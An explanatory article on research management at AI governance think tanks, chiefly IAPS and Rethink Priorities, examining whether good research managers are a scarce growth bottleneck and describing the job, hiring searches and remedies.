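# Research management in AI governance think tanks

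## The argument and where it came from

An AI governance think tank is a non-profit that researches how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence and takes its findings to the people who make those decisions. A research manager there is responsible for the work and development of a group of researchers, though the exact duties vary between organisations. Staff at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation from which one such think tank grew, have argued since about 2020 that good research managers are scarce and that this scarcity holds back the growth of research organisations. A stronger version of the argument is that, at a young organisation, one good research manager may add more than another researcher would.

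The work of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that grew out of Rethink Priorities, gives a fair idea of what these researchers produce. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* presents long studies, such as a framework for policy on remote access to advanced American computing power, alongside short memos, such as one on closing the gaps in US export controls on AI chips. The institute also trains people for policy work and advises officials in Congress and the executive branch. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists the three teams it had at launch: AI regulation, compute governance (policy on the chips and data centres that AI runs on), and international governance and China. Some of their work followed their own research agenda. The rest was quick briefings for decision-makers with an immediate need, and not all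 of these became public.

### From department to institute

Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018, as Wildeford recounted in *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and it studies animal welfare and global health as well as risks from AI. In late 2021 it was just starting a programme on AI governance. By June 2023 the AI Governance and Strategy team had 11 staff, and later that year it became IAPS. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, which reproduces the organisation's tax filing, dates the institute's launch to 2023. The launch was probably late in the year, since the announcement mentioned plans for 2024.

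The new institute did not become fully independent. In April 2026 IAPS still named Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor, the registered charity that legally houses it. Rethink Priorities' operations department handles IAPS's administration, and IAPS answers to the charity's board. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations, so its growth depends on foundations and individual donors.

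### The steps

Nobody at either organisation appears to have written the whole argument down in one place. Put the remarks of several people together and it runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers produce more and better work when someone manages them well.
2. One manager can serve several researchers.
3. Few people combine skill in management with knowledge of the field.
4. A new organisation has no layer of senior staff from which to promote managers.
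5. One good manager can therefore make several further hires possible.

The conclusion depends on the idea of a bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits an organisation's growth or output. If a team has money and good applicants but nobody to supervise them, adding a supervisor will help a good deal, while finding more applicants won't help at all. If the team can't pay salaries, another supervisor won't help it grow.

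The evidence that good management improves research comes from experience rather than measurement. GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, another research organisation in the field) wrote in its job advertisement *Research Manager* that it was "critical that our researchers have the support they need", but an employer advertising that post could be expected to say so. An essay signed "austin", *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders*, comes closer to explaining how management helps. It argues that researchers can adapt when a plan fails if their manager has explained why the project matters, but not if the manager has prescribed the method without giving reasons. The essay is equally clear that management can do damage, and gives the example of a technical manager who has the team write down their intended outcomes every morning, write again every evening and prepare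 slides for each weekly meeting. The claim therefore holds only for good managers, and a bad one may well lower the output of everyone on the team.

Rethink Priorities' budget gives an indirect clue to how many researchers one manager can serve. Wildeford estimated in 2023 that employing one more researcher for a year cost about $174,000: $87,000 in salary, $28,000 in taxes, benefits and similar costs, $31,000 in operations and $28,000 in management. If a manager costs the same in salary and benefits as a researcher, about $115,000, then $28,000 pays for roughly a quarter of a manager, or one manager for every four researchers. If managers earn more, the number of researchers per manager rises. Wildeford did not state a ratio himself, so this one is an inference from his management figure.

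The argument depends most on the claim that few people combine management skill with knowledge of the field, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. In a public question-and-answer thread that Rethink Priorities held in November 2021, Wildeford described hiring Senior Research Managers from outside, rather than developing all of the organisation's senior research talent internally, as an experiment. It had hired two people this way, and he thought it was going well but was too early to judge. His description suggests that the organisation did not expect to find ready-made candidates. Yet Abraham Rowe, then the chief operating officer, had the impression that recent hiring rounds for managers had drawn many more qualified applications than before.

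The later careers of IAPS's senior staff also suggest that people can acquire the two halves of the combination at different times. Zoe Williams, now the managing director, oversees all three research teams; before joining, she had led a language-technology research effort with 13 teams on four continents, according to IAPS's *Zoe Williams*. Amanda El-Dakhakhni, who went on to lead the compute policy team, came from law, government and advising technology companies, according to IAPS's *Amanda El-Dakhakhni*. These careers show that IAPS could fill its senior posts with people who had established themselves outside AI governance research, though not how hard such people are to find.

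The record is more definite about the missing senior layer. The staff list in the 2021 thread has four Senior Research Managers under animal welfare. Under longtermism (work on the long-run future, including AI), it has two people, Michael Aird and Linch Zhang, both Researchers. Zhang himself called the organisation's longtermist work "comparatively more junior and less proven" than its work on animals. Aird was later promoted, and his forum profile lists him as a Senior Research Manager who co-leads the AI Governance and Strategy team. But a department of two gives up a large share of its research time when it makes one of its researchers a manager, which is partly why a young team might look outside for managers.

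Wildeford came closest to stating the conclusion in the same thread. He wrote that if the outside managers worked out, and a parallel effort to improve project management did too, together they would "unlock a lot of future scalability" for Rethink Priorities and for other organisations that copied it. He gave no number and did not compare a manager with a researcher. That comparison is an inference from the earlier steps in the argument, and it holds only while management is the bottleneck.

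### How the claim developed

Aird had made a broader version of the argument in an earlier post on what he called the research pipeline of effective altruism. He observed that there were many people with the skills or the desire to do research, many important open questions, and many funders willing to pay for answers, but that research was still being completed more slowly than he would like. Something else had to be in short supply. In late 2020 he had three job offers, and he chose to divide his time between Rethink Priorities and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, planning to leave the latter after about a year. The biggest reason he gave in the 2021 thread was that effective altruism seemed most short of management and organisational capacity, that he seemed suited to supplying it through research management, and that Rethink Priorities was unusually good at growing without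 losing quality.

The same thread contains the most systematic statement from that period. Somebody asked what was keeping the organisation from its goals, and a member of staff, very probably Wildeford, replied with seven constraints on growth:

- talented researchers to hire
- useful questions to study
- the ability to give each employee "a positive and productive experience", which meant managing people and projects
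- enough operations staff
- time for newcomers to settle in and for the culture to absorb them
- a track record that would convince funders, and the organisation itself, that it deserved to grow
- money

The writer did not expect researchers or questions to run short soon, and guessed that management was the most important constraint at that moment.

Rowe, by contrast, wrote that management was probably the biggest "people-related" constraint but that funding was a bigger one. The post that opened the thread also described the organisation as short of funds, with far more qualified applicants than it could hire. The leadership therefore agreed in 2021 that managers were the scarcest kind of staff, but already disagreed about whether they were the scarcest resource overall. They were also discussing an organisation that worked mainly on animals and global health.

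Rethink Priorities tried to relieve the shortage of managers in several ways. Over the summer of 2021 it ran an internship programme that doubled the organisation's size for three months, partly so that its researchers could practise managing someone. It offered basic management training to all employees, promoted some people into management and hired others directly. It also brought in a project manager and put the whole staff on one project-tracking system. Aird and several colleagues took training from the Management Center, a non-profit, and in *Collection of collections of resources relevant to (research) management, mentorship, training, etc* he called that training "fairly useful (though with some flaws)". These measures develop new managers as much as they find existing ones. If they work quickly, the shortage is less fixed than it must be for the argument to hold.

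Aird thought that the movement's management capacity had grown faster than he expected, but that the number of interested people and the amount of money had grown too, so management remained a strong bottleneck. He added that there will always be some bottleneck, and that identifying it gives a clue to which kind of work will do the most good next. When someone asked how outsiders could help Rethink Priorities, his suggestions included testing and building their fit for research management, doing operations work, reviewing drafts as experts, and donating.

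All of this came before there was much of an AI governance team. The only direct statement about that team comes from interviews Sam Clarke held, apparently in mid-2023, with a small number of people hiring in AI governance at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies. Clarke recorded that the Rethink Priorities team had recently hired a research manager, "which was previously a bottleneck to their growth". The hire may well have been Williams, whose title was Research Manager when Aird described the team in June 2023. Clarke mentioned the bottleneck in a single clause of the interview summary, and did not say how long the post had been empty or how many hires had waited on it.

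Just afterwards, Aird described a team of 11 staff that had recently narrowed its work to four workstreams of one to three people each: compute governance, China, the conduct of AI companies, and US regulation. Most of these had started only that spring. Decision-makers wanted more work than the team could deliver, and Aird wrote that it had enough management and operations capacity to hire if it got more funding. He hoped to start recruiting for several workstreams in September or October. A month later, Wildeford called Rethink Priorities "pretty funding constrained" and said its AI department was seeking money.

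So the bottleneck had moved from management to money, apparently because of a single hire. This is the best evidence that one research manager can free a small team to grow, but it also suggests that the next manager would have been worth much less until the money arrived. Both accounts call for some caution, since the two men were seeking donations when they wrote, and an organisation raising funds has a strong incentive to present money as the one thing it lacks.

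Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy Strategy general support* describes a grant of $2,916,898 for salaries and other operating costs, including researcher development. The foundation made that grant in January 2024 and added $828,049 three months later, according to its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy general support April 2024* (2024). If the argument is right, grants of that size should make something other than money the main constraint, and management is an obvious candidate.

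Wildeford (2024) generalised from this experience in *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization*. The list resembles the one from 2021, but it drops track record, gives culture its own entry, and adds skill at strategy and prioritisation. The 2021 description of management emphasised each employee's experience, whereas in 2024 Wildeford stressed the danger that an organisation without enough managers "cannot direct talented researchers to work on the correct things." He wrote that the binding constraint may change over time, and that he had at some point faced all of them except a lack of important work to do. On this account, a shortage of managers is a phase that a growing research organisation goes through, perhaps more than once.

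In the comments, George Bridgwater said he suspected that most research organisations should be limited by strategy more than they are, because plausible projects are easy to think of and hard to prove worthwhile. Wildeford agreed, and added that an organisation with a bad strategy may not know it. If so, a team that blames a lack of managers may need better projects first, and leaders' reports of their own bottlenecks, which make up nearly all of the evidence here, are a weak guide to what is holding them back.

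Clarke's interviews give another reason for caution. Every organisation he spoke to wanted people for policy development, which means working out concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Demand was high because chances to influence policy were arising more often. Supply was limited because few people can both judge whether a policy would do good on balance and work out in detail how an institution would carry it out. GovAI in particular saw very few people who could do this work. The Rethink Priorities team had a new research manager but still hoped to hire researchers in all four of its areas. The 2021 version of the argument had assumed that many able researchers were waiting for someone to manage them. In policy development in 2023 there were few, which limited how many hires a new manager could make possible.

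## What a research manager does

The title "research manager" covers different jobs. At IAPS, a research manager leads a team and makes strategic decisions about its work. GovAI has used the title for someone who supports researchers and maintains the systems around them. On fellowship programmes, which give newcomers a few months of research experience, a research manager is closer to a coach. The claim that one good manager makes several more hires possible fits the IAPS job best, because each new researcher there needs a place under a team leader.

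### Leading a team at IAPS

In the summer of 2025, IAPS advertised for someone to run its compute policy team, which works on export controls, chip smuggling, data centre security and hardware that could help countries verify claims about the security of AI systems. The advertisement, *Senior Research Manager*, is the fullest public description of the job.

Part of a research manager's job is ordinary management, such as weekly one-to-one meetings with each researcher, coaching, performance reviews and help with careers. The manager also has to build a team whose members trust one another enough to disagree. This trust helps with another central duty, reviewing the team's work, because researchers who are comfortable admitting that an estimate is weak will tell a reviewer sooner. Other senior staff and outside experts help review the work, so the manager doesn't need to be able to check every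 technical claim alone.

A research manager also runs projects. The manager keeps work on time and up to standard, moves people between projects when an opportunity comes up, handles contracts, and holds retrospectives after projects to review what went well and badly. The manager works with a separate Policy and Engagement team so that findings reach officials who might act on them.

A research manager's greatest authority is in choosing projects. IAPS wanted these choices to reflect recent developments in AI, the largest threats and the team's strengths. Staff take a large part in the decisions and can supply specialist knowledge, but the manager has to understand the field broadly enough to combine their advice and "make strategic calls".

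The remaining duties involve people outside the team. The manager hires, makes the case for new posts in the institute's funding applications and helps researchers apply for project money. A manager who raises money well eases both a shortage of managers and a shortage of funds, which makes the two harder to distinguish. The manager also builds relationships in Washington and represents the team in public. IAPS was willing to have one person do all this in 20 to 40 hours a week, though it preferred at least 30. It encouraged people to apply even if they had not done every part of the job before, since senior colleagues could cover some of it.

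### The limit of six direct reports

IAPS limits each manager to six direct reports "to ensure high quality management". The compute team had three full-time researchers when the advertisement appeared, so a new leader could take on three more. The expected team size of three to six is also consistent with the rough ratio of one manager to four researchers implied by Wildeford's budget.

The frontier security team, which studies AI-related threats to national security, had less room. According to IAPS's matching advertisement for that team, also titled *Senior Research Manager*, it already had the equivalent of six full-time staff and was still hiring. IAPS responded to this constraint by noting that some researchers wanted to manage a few colleagues themselves. Those colleagues would become the team leader's indirect reports and would not count towards the six.

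If one of a leader's six researchers takes on two newcomers, the team grows to eight while the leader still manages six people. If three of them each take on two, it grows to twelve. The researchers who start managing lose some of their research time, and the leader learns about part of the team's work secondhand.

Neither advertisement gives a reason for the limit of six, but figures from a fellowship suggest one. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran a research fellowship in Cambridge in 2023 and later published how much time its managers spent on each fellow. Each week, they spent an hour meeting the fellow and half an hour preparing. Reading drafts, discussing ideas and careers, chatting in the office and answering messages took between zero and three more hours. Six people would therefore take between 9 and 27 hours a week. Permanent researchers probably need less attention than fellows,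 but 27 hours would leave a full-time team leader only 13 for strategy, hiring, fundraising and dealing with Washington.

### An invented project

To see how these duties fit together, suppose a congressional aide tells the compute team that a committee will hold a hearing in eight weeks on AI chip smuggling. One researcher hopes to spend six months mapping smuggling routes. Another has proposed a paper on foreign companies that rent chips remotely.

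The manager receives three competing demands on the same few people, and decides that the researcher who studies chip smuggling should write a short report on whether chips that report their own location would prevent enough smuggling to justify the cost. The manager also explains to the researcher why the longer study is being put off. If nobody chooses between the demands, both researchers will probably carry on with what interests them, and the committee will hold its hearing without evidence from either.

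The manager then helps the researcher turn the question into a plan. ERA's managers used a checklist for this: who should be involved, what success looks like, when the work is due, where to go for help, why it matters and how to approach it. In this example, the researcher brings an outline that begins with the history of export controls. The manager cuts the history, sets a deadline two weeks before the hearing and suggests a chip engineer who can check the technical section. Without that conversation, the researcher might spend three weeks on background the aide already knows.

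In the third week the researcher reports that the available trade figures do not separate AI chips from other processors. The manager can extend the deadline, drop the estimate of how many chips are smuggled, or accept a wide range. IAPS wants its researchers to quantify their answers and be honest about the uncertainty, so the manager chooses the range and lends the project a second researcher for a week. Without the weekly meeting, the problem might have come to light only when the draft was due. Real projects run into similar problems. One of the ERA fellows' plans relied on code that was supposed to be in a software library but did not exist.

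The draft comes in at the end of week five. Its summary presents the top of the range as the most likely figure. The manager sends it back with that correction and the engineer's comments, then approves the revised version. If uncorrected, this mistake would give anyone who disliked the recommendation an easy reason to dismiss the report, and perhaps the team's next one.

The manager also has to get the report to the committee, because publishing it is not enough. The manager gives the final text to the Policy and Engagement team, learns from them which offices are interested, and decides that the researcher should explain the estimate at the briefing while the manager answers questions about what the government should do. If nobody has this job, a sound report may still be unread when the hearing it was written for takes place.

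At the retrospective, the researcher says that finding usable data took twice as long as planned, and the engagement staff say that the aide kept asking what the measure would cost per chip. The manager decides to start the next project with a week of checking data and to include costs in the postponed study of smuggling routes. In the next funding application, the manager also cites the aide's interest as evidence of demand for another researcher. A team that skips the retrospective may well underestimate the time needed to find data again.

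### Supporting researchers at GovAI

A GovAI research manager would have had less say over that report. In its 2024 job advertisement, GovAI made the manager responsible for the systems that research passes through, from project selection and feedback to publication and dissemination. The manager would also arrange seminars, help find research assistants, oversee copy-editing, produce a quarterly newsletter and handle invitations for researchers to speak or collaborate. For some researchers, the manager would be "an additional source of individual support and accountability", which implies that they already had another source of support.

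The following year's version involved more work with people. GovAI now wanted someone to introduce new researchers to the organisation, oversee the allocation of mentors and hold regular one-to-one meetings with its Research Scholars, who stay for a year. The manager would also track researchers' goals and coordinate the scholars' applications for permanent posts. GovAI had about 15 full-time researchers and expected to have more than 25 within a year or two. That is far above IAPS's limit, but the job did not include regular meetings with all of them.

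The GovAI manager would make sure that researchers got thoughtful feedback on their choice of project, but would not decide what they studied. Only candidates with strong research backgrounds could expect to contribute to the organisation's research direction. In the smuggling example, such a manager might find the engineer and arrange a seminar on the draft, while the researcher and a more senior colleague settled the question. The title still meant something else at IAPS in 2026, when its *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* described the research manager as "the team's leader".

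### Coaching fellows

Fellowship programmes usually divide supervision between two people. At ERA, which Rethink Priorities sponsored, a mentor with subject expertise helped adjust the project's scope, discussed the research and commented on the results. The research manager helped select the fellows, worked on their proposals and found them mentors. Once the fellowship began, the manager tracked progress, dealt with obstacles and helped the fellow and mentor communicate.

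MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, divides the work in a similar way. *About my Job* is a personal account by Cameron, a research manager there in London in 2025 who worked mostly with participants on an extension. Cameron met each of them for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, preparing notes for mentors, helping with job applications or sorting out logistics. The total, about an hour and a half per participant each week, is also the minimum in ERA's figures.

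At that rate, fellowship managers can support more people than an IAPS team leader. In GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* post, the manager meets weekly with each of around 15 fellows on a three-month programme in London, which would take about 22 hours a week. In its *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* post, one manager is solely responsible for around 10 of the roughly 20 fellows on the Washington programme. MATS adds a layer of management when it needs more capacity, and its *Senior Research Manager* begins by managing three or four other research managers. Cameron held a post of this kind and by the end spent less than half the week on direct research management. Much of the rest went on managing other managers and on internal projects, such as finding new offices and setting up a catering system.

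Fellowship managers can manage with less subject knowledge because a mentor supplies it. Cameron found that a manager could help with a project while knowing it only in outline, by asking about priorities, collaborators and what the researcher was unsure of. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 review by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that research managers generally need some knowledge of the projects they oversee, but less than the researchers have. Most of ERA's fellows found their mentors' advice on content considerably more valuable than their managers', but for some the manager's knowledge changed the direction of the project. Managers and mentors do not always divide the work strictly. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a 2026 advertisement for a part-time post in London, describes a manager who gives 8 to 14 fellows feedback on drafts, methods and project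 direction.

The two jobs also differ in purpose. A fellowship of 8 to 12 weeks exists mainly to improve the researcher, and ERA's managers gave little thought to how each project fitted into a wider agenda. They also worried less about keeping people satisfied for years than a permanent employer would. A team leader at IAPS has to think about both the wider agenda and long-term staff satisfaction.

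### Helping researchers or choosing the research

Career advisers in this field have disagreed about which part of the job matters most. In a 2020 post on promising careers, 80,000 Hours grouped research managers with personal assistants, as "coordinating and supporting roles" that help other people have more impact. It mentioned that research managers help prioritise projects, but thought the job would typically do less good than the paths it recommended most, for people who could succeed equally in either.

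In *All of anon_ea's Comments + Replies*, the forum user anon_ea pointed out that a head of research can influence what a whole organisation studies, which is different from enabling researchers to study it. The user quoted Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, who had once thought a research manager's main task was to make each researcher more productive. Whittlestone had since come to value management that gives a group an overall strategy and a structure for working towards shared goals. She thought this kind of management was even more neglected, and that she might do much more good by building such a team than through her own research.

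Whittlestone's earlier view appears in *Bringing it all together*, a 2013 article she wrote for 80,000 Hours, based largely on a conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute. Most of the tasks it lists are forms of support, such as raising money, running events, managing budgets and dealing with the media. But the list also includes prioritising research within a department, and Whittlestone noted that a manager can consider the bigger picture where individual researchers cannot, a point that became central in her later remark.

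Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours wrote that setting strategic direction was plausibly the higher-impact version of the job. The organisation's later career review, *Research management*, says research managers sometimes help set strategy, usually when they have been researchers themselves. GovAI attached a similar condition to its 2025 post. If this holds generally, the managers who can set direction are mostly people who could be doing research instead, and hiring one may leave the field with one fewer researcher.

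The two views also imply different limits on what a manager can add. A manager who only supports researchers can at best help them do their chosen projects well, while one who chooses the projects can save a team from spending months on a question that no official is asking, or lead it to do so. The IAPS job combines the two, so skill in one-to-one meetings is not enough. A kind and well-organised leader with poor judgement about policy could have a contented team but very little influence.

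### How managers fail

The clearest case of over-management on record is a technical manager who demanded written reports twice a day. The account is second-hand, from an essayist who heard it from a researcher in London and published it in 2026. The essayist added that the team was unhappy but gave no evidence about its output. The demand probably did harm the work, though, because research takes long stretches of concentration, and reports and meetings interrupt them.

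Close supervision can also hide the problems it is supposed to reveal. The same essayist observed that poor managers reward people for reporting that everything is going to plan, whether or not it is, and considered prompt reporting of negative results a sign of a healthy group. Such a manager would have given the researcher in the smuggling example good reason to keep quiet about the trade figures.

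Cameron, who did not find it natural to push back, was more worried about being too agreeable. *About my Job* describes how plenty of support with too little criticism early on can lead someone to work unproductively, such as by running uninformative experiments. ERA added that new managers often make the mistake of fitting management into the gaps between other commitments. A small think tank runs that risk whenever it asks a researcher to start managing colleagues, as IAPS proposed to do with its indirect reports.

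ERA surveyed its fellows anonymously after the 2023 programme, and those who replied generally rated its research management highly. Some fellows appreciated a hands-off manager, while others wanted more reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with. Some wanted more unstructured time in the weekly meeting. A few thought the managers were too junior, and one felt that their manager was not very invested in the project. ERA's managers concluded that it helps to ask each person at the start what kind of support they want, and to adjust that support as the project goes on.

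More than half of the fellows responded, but ERA warned that the more critical ones may have been less likely to. How much fellows valued their managers also varied a good deal, and ERA thought this probably depended partly on how involved and available the mentor was. The arrangement IAPS advertises gives researchers no separate mentor, so a weak team leader there could do more damage than a weak manager on a fellowship.

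## How scarce research managers are

A weak team leader can do so much damage that a small think tank has good reason to turn down anyone it has doubts about, so a post can attract plenty of applicants and still stay empty. The claim that research managers are scarce is about how many candidates an employer would accept. Employers rarely publish that number, so outsiders have to judge from how organisations search, whom they appoint and what they tell interviewers.

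### The searches at IAPS

In the summer of 2025, IAPS was looking for two team leaders, one for compute policy and one for frontier security. For the compute post, IAPS wanted at least six years of research, policy or similar experience, some of it related to AI or another emerging technology. Candidates also needed experience managing a team and a broad understanding of AI policy. IAPS preferred, but did not require, specialist knowledge, such as of export controls, and experience in the US government. The salary range was $111,000 to $220,000, to make room for people with much longer careers.

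IAPS's selection process had five stages: application questions that could take up to two hours, a 45-minute interview, a written task of about five hours, a longer interview, and reference checks. Candidates could spend nearly eight hours before the second interview, and some people with demanding jobs will not give that much time to an application that may fail. IAPS hoped to finish each stage within two weeks, so even a search that kept to this schedule could take ten weeks.

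The deadline was 10 August, but IAPS said it would keep processing applications until it had filled both posts. At the top of the advertisement, IAPS states that it is hiring on a rolling basis, a line it probably added after the deadline. It may have failed to find suitable people in the first round, or it may equally have wanted to stay open to good candidates who applied late. IAPS did not publish how many people applied, how many passed the written task or whether anyone refused an offer.

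Both teams did get leaders. Amanda El-Dakhakhni, who already worked at the institute, became the director in charge of compute policy, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*, apparently from later in 2025. The frontier security team's research director and deputy both came from outside. The director, Brianna Rosen, had run an AI initiative at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University, and had earlier worked at the White House National Security Council (IAPS, *Brianna Rosen*). Her deputy, Nick Yap, had spent ten years helping to build the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab from 2 staff to 50 (IAPS, *Nick Yap*).

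The compute appointment is consistent with the scarcity claim but is weak evidence for it. IAPS may have promoted El-Dakhakhni because no outsider was good enough, or because she was the best of several good candidates. The frontier security appointments are harder to reconcile with a severe shortage, since IAPS found two experienced leaders for one team. But it has not said when either joined, so the search may have been quick or very slow.

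In early 2026, IAPS ran a third search, this one to replace a research manager who was moving to a new position in May. The new hire would lead the four-person International Strategy team. IAPS preferred applications before 15 March but would keep the post open until it was filled. This time the hiring process had four stages, and IAPS set no minimum years of experience. Candidates still needed experience managing people, but supervising fellows counted, and they did not need deep expertise in both of the team's lines of work. IAPS may have relaxed its requirements because good candidates were hard to find. But the post was also more junior, with a top salary of $130,000, and that alone could explain the difference.

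IAPS does not appear to have announced a hire. By November 2026 it was not hiring for any position, so it had either filled the post or stopped looking.

Three searches for managers in less than a year could reflect growth and promotions rather than a shortage, since an institute that expands and promotes its managers will keep advertising for new ones even if it fills every vacancy within weeks. The compute team was recruiting more researchers when it advertised for a leader. Renan Araujo had led the International Strategy team as its research manager before he became Director of Programs, in the same round of changes that promoted El-Dakhakhni.

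Advertised salaries at IAPS are weak evidence against a special shortage of research managers. If managers were much scarcer than senior researchers, an employer might be expected to offer them more. In 2026 IAPS advertised almost identical ranges, $110,000 to $130,000 for a manager and $111,000 to $130,000 for a senior researcher. The evidence is weak because IAPS sets salaries by a formula based on title, experience and location, and a charity may be slow to raise pay even for people it badly needs. A better test would compare how long the two kinds of post stay open and how many acceptable candidates each attracts. IAPS was recruiting for both kinds in 2025 and 2026, so it may well have the figures.

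### What employers told surveys and interviewers

In its 2026 review of careers in growing organisations, 80,000 Hours relied on two recent surveys of hiring managers, one of its own and one by a grantmaker it did not name. The surveys cover AI safety as a whole, which includes governance and technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. Organisations struggled most to fill senior posts in management and operations, including heads of operations, executives' chiefs of staff and experienced managers of people or programmes. 80,000 Hours did not give the surveys' dates, the number of respondents or the figures behind the ranking.

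A team leader at IAPS would count as a senior people manager, so this finding gives the scarcity claim some support. But most of the other jobs on the list involve running an organisation's hiring, finances and internal systems, and people who can do those jobs could be scarce even if people who can lead a research team are not. 80,000 Hours wrote only one thing about research managers in particular, which was that the field's growth had increased demand for them. It also reported that one expert found good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers because fewer candidates were interested, but programme managers mainly run events, workshops and fellowships.

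For MATS Research, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical employers told him that they lacked senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops, so an organisation may have the money to hire more people but still be unable to take them on. It then hires only people who need little supervision and turns away promising candidates who need more. Wildeford and Aird described nearly the same bottleneck at Rethink Priorities.

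However, the shortage Teichman heard about was of senior researchers who can mentor. They need enough technical judgement to tell a junior colleague that an experiment is not worth running, whereas a fellowship research manager can leave that judgement to the mentor. Hiring more coaches would not fully relieve this shortage, but hiring more team leaders like those at IAPS might.

The evidence on governance is thinner still, and MATS Research cautioned that its observations there came from fewer interviews. Governance employers mainly lacked people who combine knowledge of policy with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how policy gets made. MATS Research also reported growing demand, especially in governance and policy, for what it calls "Amplifiers", people who facilitate research, manage projects across organisations and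 turn technical work into action. That description includes some research managers, but Teichman commented that governance roles only broadly fit the type. One of his examples was someone who can put a high-level idea into effect inside government, which is not the same as managing a team.

MATS Research called its report a synthesis of interview impressions and "not a quantitative study". When a reader asked how well the employers' predictions in its 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had specifically checked. MATS also trains researchers and was asking for donations when it published the report, so it had some interest in finding that the field needs more training. The finding may still be right, and the account of overstretched mentors is plausible. But other writing on talent in AI safety draws heavily on MATS and its staff, so several articles that agree may not be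 independent evidence. Some of that writing describes research managers as especially hard to find, but it is discussing technical research and gives no figures.

Clarke's 2023 interviews are still the most detailed public account of what AI governance employers want. The employers mostly asked for people who could develop policy. Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI governance think tanks on how hard it is to hire a research manager.

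### Why there might be too few

The usual explanation for the shortage is that the field trains researchers but not research managers. Fellowships at organisations such as GovAI, IAPS, ERA and MATS attract thousands of applicants for a small number of places. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* begins with two weeks in Washington, where fellows meet an expert supervisor, train in AI systems and policy, and work on their projects. The fellowship is good preparation for a research job, but supervising others is not part of a fellow's role.

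In spring 2026, people who run training programmes estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They counted about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with around 300 participants.

A field needs far fewer managers than researchers. If 2,000 new researchers all found permanent jobs and each manager took six of them, they would need about 330 managers. The real number is lower because many fellows won't find such jobs. But the 300 people in the other programmes include future recruiters, grantmakers and event organisers, and perhaps only a small share of them will manage research. There therefore seems to be too little management training, but the shortfall is much smaller than a comparison of 2,000 with 300 implies.

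In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) explained how such an imbalance could sustain itself. Fellowships choose people for their research ability, and those who get in are more likely to stay in the field, so they make up much of the pool from which organisations fill non-research jobs. Young people see that fellowships are the established way in, so they aim for research even when they might be better at something else. Employers also want evidence that a candidate cares about the mission, which a fellowship provides. Clay, who had spent six months applying to fellowships without success, based this on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with people in the field.

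To illustrate the last step, Clay imagined two applicants for a senior job managing people. One is a researcher who went through MATS and later became a research manager. The other has a business degree and a career managing people at a technology company, and discovered AI safety midway through that career. Clay expected many employers to see the researcher as more committed, even if the other applicant had spent a lot of spare time on AI safety.

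A commenter who had done a lot of hiring agreed that the researcher would get the job, but for a different reason. The commenter had trained people like the researcher to be adequate managers, but did not think the other applicant could be taught enough technical understanding to set priorities well. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, having tried to teach mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out.

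If the commenters are right, research fellowships are already the first stage of training for managers, but a second stage, in which researchers learn to manage, is missing. Any shortage might then shrink as the large recent cohorts gain experience. But both commenters were talking about technical work. In governance, the essential knowledge is partly about how governments behave, and someone who has spent years in a ministry or a policy institute may already have it, as Rosen's career illustrates.

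The survey evidence that Clay cited is also open to dispute. The 25 effective altruism leaders surveyed ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the skills most worth recruiting for. Clay described the top seven skills as all related to management or communications, but the commenter with hiring experience objected that leadership, strategy and government expertise are neither. The survey also covered effective altruism in general rather than AI governance specifically.

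It is unclear whether few people want these jobs. Clay knew of only three full-time AI safety fellowships for people who did not want to be researchers, and none accepted more than 2% of applicants. Research management is open to people without technical training, so it could attract as many applicants as research does. Nobody has published figures for research manager posts that would settle this. Organisers of training programmes say that non-research posts in general may each draw hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements, compared with dozens for a research post. They based this on their own experience and anecdotes from other organisations, and were launching a programme to fill the gap at the time. If they are roughly right, many people apply but few combine general competence, commitment and knowledge of the field.

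80,000 Hours also suggested that combination is hard to find because managers, unlike researchers who can share their papers, have little to show an employer as evidence of good judgement. Employers want to see sound strategic decisions made within AI safety, which people outside the field have few chances to make. Experienced managers also tend to have families and demanding jobs, so they have less time for the courses and conferences where younger candidates become known. Employers may therefore be overlooking good managers who already exist, which would explain some of the shortage.

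### Four remedies

Promoting from within has had the most visible results of any remedy. IAPS found a leader for its compute team this way, and 80,000 Hours reported that many organisations now prefer to train and promote junior staff because they struggle to hire experienced people who share their outlook. One expert said they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Promotion takes time away from research, and if the person promoted was already a manager, someone else has to take over the old team. It can also hide a shortage, because a researcher who takes over a team out of duty fills the vacancy whether or not the job suits them. IAPS has published nothing about how the compute team's work changed under its new leader.

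Management training ought to be most useful to researchers who are about to be promoted. Almost the only evidence for the course that Aird and his colleagues took is his own lukewarm assessment. Practice may be more useful, and fellowships can provide it. Dave Banerjee, for example, went through the IAPS fellowship, became a researcher on the compute team and also works as a research manager at ERA, according to IAPS's careers page. IAPS counts supervising fellows as management experience, so a researcher can gain that experience without first finding an employer who will let them manage a team.

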